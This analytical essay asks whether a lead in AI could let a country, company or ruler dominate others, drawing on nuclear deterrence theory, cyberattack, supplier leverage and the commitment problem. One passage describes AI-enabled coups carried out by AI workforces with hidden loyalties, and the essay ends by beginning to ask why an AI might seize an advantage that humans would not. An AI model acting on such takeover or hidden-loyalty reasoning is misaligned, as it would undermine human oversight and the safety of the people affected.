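Britain's share grew twelvefold in 130 years but did not reach a quarter in any of these years, and the United States had passed it by 1900. In 1913 Britain's share was 14.0 per cent and Germany's was 17.7, according to Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook*, which may use a different measure of output. Britain had passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

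Some of the United States' gain came from its fast-growing population, but it also caught up with Britain per head. Macmillan reprints Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrialisation per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Britain rose from 64 in 1860 to 115 in 1913, while the United States rose from 21 to 126. If progress was steady between the dates of the estimates, the United States was about 43 years behind Britain in 1860 and 36 years behind in 1900, but had overtaken it by 1913. Davidson's simplest example assumes that a follower stays a fixed number of years behind, and these estimates are evidence against that assumption.

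Britain's lead over poorer countries lasted much longer. In Bairoch's estimates, its industrialisation per head was about 1.4 times India's in 1750 and more than 50 times India's in 1913. Agustín Bénétrix and his co-authors found that industrialisation in the world's poorer regions did not peak until 1950–1973. Britain ruled India for much of the time it was falling behind, so industry spread slowly there for political as well as economic reasons. By 1900 Europe and the United States together made about 86 per cent of the world's manufactures. A group of early industrialisers had outgrown most other countries, although no single country had outgrown the rest of the world. This is closer to what Davidson expects of a bloc.

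The British case is less informative about very fast growth. In 1860 a lead of about 43 years made Britain roughly three times as industrialised per head as the United States. If economies doubled every two years, a four-year lead would produce a larger gap, a factor of four. Britain's failure to keep its methods secret for decades doesn't show that a leader in AI would fail to keep its own methods secret for four years.

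### Taking resources in space

A country that fails to keep its technology secret might still make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country able to collect all of the sun's energy could increase its output a billionfold, if raw materials did not run short. A country that controlled the solar system would be extremely hard to catch up with, even for rivals with equally good technology.

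Suppose two countries have equal resources on Earth, but one has technology nine times as productive and so makes 90 per cent of their combined output. Once technology reaches its limits, the follower can catch up, and the leader's share falls to 50 per cent. But if the leader takes 90 per cent of the resources in space while it is still ahead, it keeps about 90 per cent of output even after the follower has copied all its technology. The leader needs no special advantage in space to do this, since its share of space resources only matches its share of output.

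Expanding into space could also turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, but only if a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system, which is a much less certain premise. This might be possible if the first to arrive could claim the best sites and use them to build the equipment for claiming the rest. If other countries could launch their own missions in time, the leader might get only 60 per cent, and its relative position would stay the same. They would have good reason to try if they expected the leader to become strong enough to dominate them. The leader might persuade them to hold back by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth. Davidson considers a winner-takes-all contest plausible but does not try to settle whether it would happen.

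## Whether an AI lead gives military or political control

North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet none of them can safely invade it, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world would face the same problem with every nuclear-armed state. A large economy is therefore not enough to turn an AI lead into military or political control. A leader in AI might gain power over others through better weapons, attacks on their computer systems, or their dependence on its products. The people who control a country's AI might also use it to take over that country from within.

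### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

A nuclear-armed state deters attack as long as it can strike back. To gain a decisive advantage over such a state, an AI leader would have to remove that ability and be confident that it had succeeded. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* for Foreign Affairs, described three ways to do this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The leader could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop the rival's missiles. It could also combine them.

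Being confident of success is very hard. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance that none did would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent.

If missile defences then stopped nine in ten of the surviving warheads, each of the 300 warheads would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. The leader would still face a 26 per cent risk (1 − 0.999^300) that at least one did.

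In practice the failures would not be independent. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single miss could be catastrophic. The whole plan might also depend on a detection method that the rival had learned to fool. If the leader thought there was a 10 per cent chance of that, no improvement in its missiles could raise its confidence in success above 90 per cent. A trial run couldn't settle the doubt, because only a real attack would fully test the plan.

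Strategists disagree about whether a leader has to get this close to perfection. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think so, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On this view, an AI lead that only reduced the expected damage could still make the leader's threats more believable. But the rival would have to believe that the leader would sacrifice two cities over the dispute, and few disputes are important enough to justify that loss.

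### The argument that AI could defeat deterrence

Most arguments that AI could defeat deterrence assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites several writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who think that whoever builds it first could take over the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would go further, overturning the nuclear balance itself and letting the state decide its rivals' fate.

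The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between the only country with superintelligence and the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. The Aztecs had no means of retaliating against Spanish cities, so the comparison assumes that the other side cannot retaliate, which is the point in dispute.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming attacks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the rival can overwhelm any defence by adding missiles. But if AI does most of the engineering and an interceptor costs $100,000, the leader can add interceptors more cheaply than the rival can add missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s.

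Pimpale's numbers don't quite support his example. Cutting the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold cut would only bring it down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research and administration make up between 49 and 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall two- to threefold. For a tenfold cut, the remaining costs, which include materials, components and technicians, would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. However, a leader with a much larger economy could still win if interceptors and missiles cost the same, so Pimpale's argument is stronger if the leader is already far ahead economically.

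### Fearon's case for countermeasures

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive a rival's lead in AI (in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a Perry World House collection that RAND published in 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country could usually destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities even while losing on the battlefield.

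Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid much stronger opponents.

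To escape this auction, the leader would need a nearly perfect attack or defence. Fearon thinks a rival could prevent either without equally good AI. It could hide and move its weapons, add decoys or find other means of delivery. It could also choose among its options at random, which even a superintelligent opponent could not predict. The leader has to defeat all of these measures because the rival needs only one to work. AI might also help the rival hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI could improve deception enough to preserve deterrence.

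Fearon complains that some people answer every countermeasure by imagining another power for AI, even the ability to brainwash the officers who control the weapons. He is right that such an argument can't be refuted. But his side can also imagine a countermeasure to every advance, and the rival would still have to build it in time.

### Whether the rival would have time to respond

Governments usually change their strategic weapons very slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that they might be unable to keep up if AI greatly accelerated science. Winter-Levy thinks the result depends on how fast the leader turns progress in AI into an advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. Suppose the leader needs three years to prepare a disarming attack, and the rival needs two years to build countermeasures. The rival is safe if it notices the preparations within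 the first year. If AI cuts the leader's preparation to six months and the rival still needs two years, the rival will be exposed for at least eighteen months.

The cost advantage Pimpale describes is also temporary if the rival can get comparable AI, because the rival's missiles would become cheaper too. A four-month lead, roughly the current lag of open-weight models, would be of little use for a building programme that took years.

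A rival would probably notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors, but it might miss a large improvement in how the leading country analyses information it already collects. That makes better analysis the more dangerous kind of advance. The leading country would still have to test the new methods, persuade its own officials to rely on them and change its plans. Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply accept that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons.

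History gives Fearon some support. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. According to Winter-Levy, this advantage never came close to making a disarming attack possible. The case is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which a rival might have only months to respond.

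An AI lead may also frighten rivals without giving the leader control over them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the mere impression that an adversary can find a state's weapons could undermine deterrence. A state that fears this may build more warheads, keep its launchers moving or let junior officers fire them. Those steps help its weapons survive an attack but also make an accidental launch more likely. A RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering other countries' AI-enabled forces, rather than on winning a race to AGI.

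### Non-nuclear states and cyberattacks

A leader needs a much smaller advantage to take territory from a state without nuclear weapons. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects similar opportunities for the first countries that use better military AI. They might also take land that a nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. He guesses that the technology will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. He thinks the most important military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to reorganise its arms industry, which depends heavily on politics.

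Cyberattacks could also reach nuclear-armed states, but so far governments have rarely achieved broad or lasting effects with them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) blames unpredictable effects, complicated secrecy rules and a shortage of experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage. A country with thousands of automated experts could attack far more systems at once, but it might still not know whether a power grid would stay down for an hour or a month.

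A cyber lead may produce one severe shock more easily than lasting control, because an attack gives the victim a chance to find and repair the weakness, and a nuclear-armed victim can threaten nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear communications would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical force or overthrow the rival's government. He also points out that if both sides have broken into each other's systems, neither can be sure its own weapons will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

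Winter-Levy nevertheless considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's nuclear command networks. Even a short delay in the rival's response could give the leading state time to find the rival's submarines and launchers. Outsiders can't judge the danger well, because governments keep the weaknesses and defences of these networks secret. It is also unclear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

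### Cutting off customers

In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal suggests that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or compute during a dispute over taxes or regulation.

An AI supplier's leverage over a foreign customer comes from the time the customer needs to switch. Suppose a country's banks, hospitals and ministries use a foreign model, and losing it would cost them $10 billion a year until they replaced it. If replacing it took two years, the country would lose $20 billion, so it might accept a demand that cost it $15 billion. The supplier might lose only $1 billion a year in sales, so its threat to cut off access would be easy to believe. If the country could switch to an open-weight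 model within a month, it would lose less than $1 billion and the threat would have little force, even if the supplier's lead in quality were the same.

Cutting off one customer weakens the threat to cut off others. Suppose a country would lose $20 billion if its supplier cut it off, and could keep a substitute ready for $3 billion a year. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a cutoff each year, its expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the substitute isn't worth buying. If the supplier then cuts off a neighbour and the country raises its estimate to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to $4 billion a year, which is more than the substitute costs. Every other customer can make the same calculation, so the supplier may lose influence over many countries by punishing one.

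The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are already trying to build parts of their own AI industries. Segal doubts that they can match the leaders if the best models continue to need enormous amounts of compute. But a substitute can keep a hospital running without being the best model. Segal also warns that if Washington politicises its relations with AI companies, foreign partners will distrust American AI and be slower to adopt it.

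Chips may give a supplier more lasting leverage than models do, because few companies can make advanced chips. An export ban normally leaves the buyer with the chips it already has. *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, another chapter of the Perry World House collection, suggests enforcing safety standards partly with chips that the supplier could switch off remotely. A remote shutdown could deprive a customer of the time to adapt that it would have under an export ban, so governments would probably avoid such chips if they had an alternative.

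### Whether a company could overpower governments

At the end of his essay for Forethought, Davidson considers the most extreme version of this question, whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all the world's mental labour, measured by quality, but would still need machines and factories.

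Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. He imagines a company that has acquired $1 trillion of capital capable of reproducing itself and has nine months before another company catches up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion.

He had estimated, though, that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, and the rest of the world would be building too. Davidson later decided that the relevant moment was the end of a software intelligence explosion, when better technology might make faster doubling more plausible. The company would therefore need either to manufacture extraordinarily fast or to hold a monopoly for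 years.

A company would find it easier than a country to stop its technology from spreading, because its managers can refuse sales that would help competitors. But its factories and data centres would be on some government's territory. That government could tax or seize them, a court could order the company to break up, and the police could arrest its managers. Davidson expects the company to fight in court and try to make the government too reliant on its services to act against it. He also thinks the government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene.

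A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, gives some evidence about their relative power today. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation for companies whose products it considers a danger to military systems. At the time, American forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran. Segal thinks the Pentagon was apparently trying to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies.

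The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests that a leading AI company can refuse a government's terms but can't easily escape punishment for doing so. The Pentagon could damage Anthropic's business, while Anthropic's main leverage was that the armed forces were using its product. That leverage might grow if the government came to depend on one company for more of its work. But to use it, the company would have to be willing to let military operations fail, and the government could respond by taking control of its data centres.

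Segal concludes that the United States has no stable balance of power between AI companies and the state. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. He has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

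### Taking over a state from within

Someone who already has authority in a company or government may not need to defeat the state to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects could do this. Such a person might create an AI workforce loyal only to them, perhaps in ways others would find hard to detect. This workforce might also control armies of robots and drones.

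The danger comes from replacing people who could refuse to cooperate. Suppose a coup needs the work of 1,000 soldiers and officials, and fails if 200 of them refuse. If AI systems that obey the plotter do 900 of these jobs, the coup can succeed even if all the remaining 100 people refuse. In Pettit's terms, the plotter would have removed a check that didn't depend on his goodwill.

The usual argument against the idea that an AI lead gives political control is that governments control territory, courts and armed force. This argument is strong when the leader is a company that has a very capable model but no access to weapons or ministries. It is weaker when a head of state attempts a coup with AI, because the head of state already commands much of the force that would have to stop it. It also gets weaker as governments hand more of their work to AI.

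A government could keep human officers in charge of weapons, use AI from several suppliers and let outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties. Anyone plotting to seize power would then have to win over people and corrupt several systems. Fearon thinks that if AI had unlimited powers, racing to build it would make little sense, because no checks could be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

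### How large a lead each route needs

Disarming a major nuclear power would take an extreme lead that lasted long enough for the leader to build and deploy the necessary forces. A small nuclear arsenal is more vulnerable. If the leader had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, it would have a 74 per cent chance of destroying all of a 30-warhead arsenal, compared with 5 per cent for a 300-warhead arsenal. But a 26 per cent chance of losing a city may still deter the leader. A company that tried to outgrow the rest of the world would also need an extreme lead, and would have to keep its own government from interfering.

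A modest lead could be enough to take territory from a non-nuclear state or seriously damage it with cyberattacks. A supplier's leverage over its customers depends less on the size of its lead than on how long customers would need to replace the product. A coup does not require a lead over other countries, because a ruler could use the world's second-best AI if the army and ministries relied on it and nobody else could inspect it. Frequent changes at the top of the model rankings therefore give people little protection against supplier leverage or a coup, unless their government can change suppliers quickly and check what its systems are doing.

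## Why a leading power might suppress its rivals

A country that could dominate its rivals would still need a reason to do so. It might want their land or markets, but the best-known arguments start from fear. Even a leader that wants nothing from its rivals may worry about what they will do once they catch up, and decide to suppress them while it can.

### Hobbes on striking first

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people living without a government quarrel because of competition, distrust and the desire for glory. Distrust alone can make peaceful people attack. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so strength doesn't make anyone safe. Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection was "anticipation", which meant mastering other people until none of them could be a danger. He added that because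 some people enjoy conquest, those who would be content with what they have cannot survive for long by defence alone.

Suppose neither you nor your neighbour wants anything the other has. If you attacked him, you would lose 20 units but remove the danger from him, while if he surprised you with an attack, you would lose 100. It makes sense to attack if you think there is more than a 20 per cent chance that he will attack you. You put the chance at 15 per cent, so you leave him alone. Then you hear that he has become afraid of you, and you raise your estimate to 25 per cent. You now have a reason to attack him.

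Hobbes saw the same distrust between kings, who kept forts, guns and spies on their borders. But he thought it did less harm there, because a king's preparations for war also protected his subjects' work. A state is also much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a person is, especially if it has nuclear weapons.

### How Mearsheimer gets from fear to hegemony

The political scientist John Mearsheimer built a theory of great powers on similar reasoning. He calls it offensive realism, and Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, lists its five assumptions:

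1. No government stands above the states, a condition that theorists call anarchy.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is a great power's primary goal, because it needs to survive to pursue any other.
5. Great powers are rational, and consider the long-term as well as the short-term effects of what they do.

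None of these assumptions makes any state aggressive. Mearsheimer first argues that states fear one another, because even a small chance that a well-armed neighbour has malign intentions is frightening. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he says a "9-1-1" problem makes the fear worse, since a state in trouble has no emergency number to call. It therefore has to protect itself, and the best way is to be especially powerful. Its safety depends on its power relative to potential rivals, so it becomes safer by gaining at their expense. It is safest as the hegemon, by which Mearsheimer means the only great power in the system.

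Oceans make it almost impossible to dominate the whole world by force. Mearsheimer therefore expects the strongest states to seek hegemony in their own region and, as he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2004), to keep any rival from dominating another. He thinks a state could achieve global hegemony only if its nuclear superiority were so great that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Some people hope or fear that a lead in AI would provide a similar advantage.

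If Mearsheimer is right, every great power has a motive to suppress its rivals, even a peaceful democracy that is content with what it has. But he expects states to expand only when they would gain more than they lose, and otherwise to wait for a better moment, so his claim is milder in practice than it sounds.

### How much power a state needs

Kenneth Waltz shared nearly all of Mearsheimer's assumptions but concluded that states mainly want to keep their position and need only an "appropriate" amount of power, a view usually called defensive realism. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, traces the disagreement to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers want a great deal of security.

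Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding attack for a generation. Doubling its army would raise this to 90 per cent, a second doubling to 95, and a third to 97.5. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last and adds half as much safety, so most governments would eventually stop and spend the money on something else. Mearsheimer thinks the returns can increase instead, because a state that is already far ahead can expand more cheaply. He also doubts that a state can know how much power will be enough in twenty years, which is a reason to seek hegemony now.

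Even if hegemony would make a state safe, trying to get it may not. Slenzok points out that four of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses failed: those of Napoleon's France, Germany under Wilhelm II and again under Hitler, and imperial Japan. Only the United States succeeded, against unusually weak neighbours. Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if it makes no attempt, 99 per cent if an attempt succeeds and 50 per cent if it fails. With a one in five chance of success, an attempt would reduce its chance of survival to

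0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent.

This is a strong objection to the last step of Mearsheimer's argument, though five cases are too few to estimate the odds reliably. In the four failures, the opposing coalitions also had time to form and fight. An AI leader might hope to act before its rivals could form a coalition. If its chance of success were 95 per cent, the attempt would raise its chance of survival to about 97 per cent.

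### When restraint makes a state safer

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis described how a state that arms to protect itself may frighten a neighbour, which then arms as well and leaves the first state no safer. He argued that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons can be told apart, two peaceful states can both feel safe.

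*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows how an advantage to the attacker can undermine peace. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, each can expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from attacking. Each would then need at least 0.55 to stay peaceful, a total of 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. If the attacker's chance were 0.55, each would need only 0.45, and an even split would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that the attacker's advantage is often large enough to rule out a peaceful split. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, yet they had long been at peace with the same weapons.

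Jervis's second test is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. This is hard with AI, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help either to repair them or to exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A leading power may therefore find it hard to show that its systems are defensive.

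Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that self-interested states often have good reason to cooperate. Competing is risky too, because a state may lose an arms race. A state that limits its own forces also gives others evidence about its aims, because a state bent on conquest would give up more by accepting such limits. Mearsheimer treats uncertainty about a rival's intentions as a reason to seek power, but Glaser argues that the rival may only want to be safe, in which case threatening it creates an enemy for no benefit. Restraint can still be disastrous if the rival is aggressive and can exploit it quickly.

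John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why the most powerful state might accept limits on itself. He studied the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war could dominate the weaker states or leave them to themselves, but it could also bind itself to rules and give them a say. The weaker states would then have less reason to fear or resist it. In return, the winner would get an international order that might outlast its superiority.

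Suppose a leader can take 70 a year by force for ten years, but its resentful rivals then catch up and leave it only 30 a year for the next twenty. Its total is 1,300. If it instead accepts rules that give it 60 a year for the first ten years and 50 a year for the next twenty, its total is 1,600. If it expected to stay on top for all thirty years, however, it would do better by using force, which would bring in 2,100. By this reasoning, a leader has more reason to restrain itself when it expects its lead to fade.

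But the bargain is attractive only if the other states keep to the rules after they have become strong. Ikenberry thinks institutions can last because states build their policies around them and would lose by leaving. Institutions are more likely to last if the rising states also benefit from them. But if nothing will hold the rising states to the bargain, the leading state may have a reason to attack before it loses its lead.

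### The commitment problem

Fearon starts from the fact that war wastes things the two sides could have shared. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 1 in every period, and each would lose 0.1 a period by fighting. Each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. Anarchy and conflicting interests therefore cannot explain a war by themselves, because something must also stop the two sides from making a deal.

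One obstacle is secrecy. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims and explaining its plans would have helped them win. Two governments could disagree in the same way about the military value of their AI.

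The other obstacle, the commitment problem, can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose the first state's chance of winning is 0.5 now but will drop to 0.1 in the next period and stay there. A war would settle the dispute for good. Each state values every period at 0.9 times the one before, so a steady payment is worth ten times its amount per period (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10). If the declining state fights now, it can expect

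0.4 × 10 = 4.

To keep the peace, the rising state could let it have everything in the first period, which is worth 1. From then on, the rising state would win a war with probability 0.9, so it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period by fighting. Nobody would believe a promise that it would settle for less. The declining state can therefore hope for at most 0.2 a period, and peace is worth no more than

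1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10) = 2.8.

So the declining state fights, although both states would do better under a binding agreement. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each, compared with 4 from a war, but nobody can enforce it. The limit on what a rising state can credibly offer comes from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). Fearon's version is harsher, because the rising state takes as much as it can without provoking a war. With these numbers, the declining state would get nothing after the first period, and peace would be worth only 1 to it.

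Powell concludes that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.25, it could hope for 0.35 a period, and peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than war. The same total decline is less dangerous if it happens slowly. Suppose the chance fell by 0.1 a period until it reached 0.1. The rising state could let its rival keep everything for the first four periods and 0.2 a period after that, which is worth about 4.75. The rising state would have no reason to break this deal early, because it would gain more by waiting until it was stronger.

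Neither state in the example is greedy or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It may not even expect an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a lot of power over the price of oil, even though it would not have invaded the United States.

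Germany's position in 1914 was similar. Its leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let Russia press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it produced the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

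Powell describes another motive, which is to avoid the continuing cost of deterrence. Suppose a leader must spend $100 billion a year forever to deter a rival. Discounted as before, that is a cost of $1 trillion. A war that removed the threat for $600 billion would be cheaper, even if the rival were never going to grow stronger.

### Growing leads and fading leads

A follower has reason to strike if it expects the leader to pull away. Such a follower is the declining state in the example, even if it grows richer every year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant.

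A leader has reason to attack if it expects its rival to catch up. Suppose its probability of winning a war is 0.9 now but will fall to 0.5 once the rival has copied its technology. With the same costs and discounting, war now is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Peace is worth at most 1 today and 0.6 a period after that, or 6.4 in total, so the leader attacks. If it expected its probability of winning to fall only to 0.7, peace could be worth up to 8.2, which is more than war, and it would not have this reason to attack.

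The spread of technology makes a lasting monopoly less likely, because rivals catch up. But a leader that knows its advantage is temporary may want to use it before it disappears. The danger of this is greatest when the lead is large enough to decide a war and is about to shrink suddenly. If followers are never far behind, the leader has no decisive lead to use, and if they catch up gradually, it loses little by waiting. The theft of a leader's best model, or a rival's sudden access to advanced chips, might therefore be more dangerous than the steady spread of ideas.

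These examples assume that a war ends the rivalry permanently. An attack on a rival's data centres might only delay it, because its engineers could rebuild them underground in a few years. That makes an early strike much less valuable than the calculation suggests. It might still appeal to a leading power that expected an intelligence explosion to make its position permanent before the rival could rebuild.

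The examples also assume that a war does fairly little damage. If it reduced each side's payoff by 0.5 a period, which is still a smaller loss than a nuclear war might cause, a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning could expect only 0.4 a period from fighting, or 4 in total. Its rival could gain nothing by fighting later, so it could credibly offer the leader a deal worth much more than 4. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they think many politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

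A leader can also suppress its rivals by methods less damaging to itself than war, such as cutting off their supply of chips. Powell's reasoning covers any use of power that harms the state using it but secures it a larger share of the future. If such a measure works and does the leader little harm, even a modest expected decline may be a reason to use it.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. An AI leader whose advantage was growing might likewise protect itself by sharing technology with a frightened follower. This would be harder if the follower could use a small transfer to overtake the leader.

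Companies can often settle a rivalry more easily, through a buyout of the kind Salant described. Courts will enforce the deal, so neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill. Competition law rightly blocks some of these deals because they may harm customers, but a dominant firm that cannot make a deal may have more reason to try to exclude the newcomer.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American leaders knew that the monopoly would end, so the commitment problem gave them a motive to act against the Soviet Union before it caught up.

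Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear advantage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let only firm allies have atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's ability to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they refused.

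An ultimatum would have run into the commitment problem too. Fearon describes how Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it could not trust him to stop there. The Soviet Union would have had the same reason to refuse an American demand to give up its bomb project, since agreeing would have left it weaker against the next demand. It had already rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

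The small American stockpile explains much of the government's restraint in the early years. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready for use and few aircraft could carry them, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing.

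The growing American stockpile was also a reason to wait. An attack in 1948 would have been much more effective than one in 1946, provided the Soviet Union still had no bomb. American officials thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The United States had roughly 300 atomic bombs by the end of 1950, against a handful of Soviet ones, and still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation for its restraint. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned his speech. President Truman said a few days later that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. He also had moral objections to the bomb. In 1948, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, who ran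 the atomic energy programme, Truman said it was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

The episode is evidence against the idea that a leader with a temporary advantage will always use it. It is weaker evidence that a leader would hold back if it expected to win easily and with few deaths, because American leaders never had that option. They would have had to kill millions of people, probably lose western Europe for a time and then occupy an enormous country. A future leader that could disable a rival's weapons without killing many people would be much more tempted to attack, and Truman's moral objection would have less force.

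### Why an AI might use an advantage that people would not

Bostrom thinks people and governments may not use even a decisive advantage, partly because they are reluctant to gamble what they have. They usually value extra resources less than their first ones. Many settle for what is good enough, or follow moral rules that forbid conquest whatever the benefits. They may also be unsure that their advantage is decisive.

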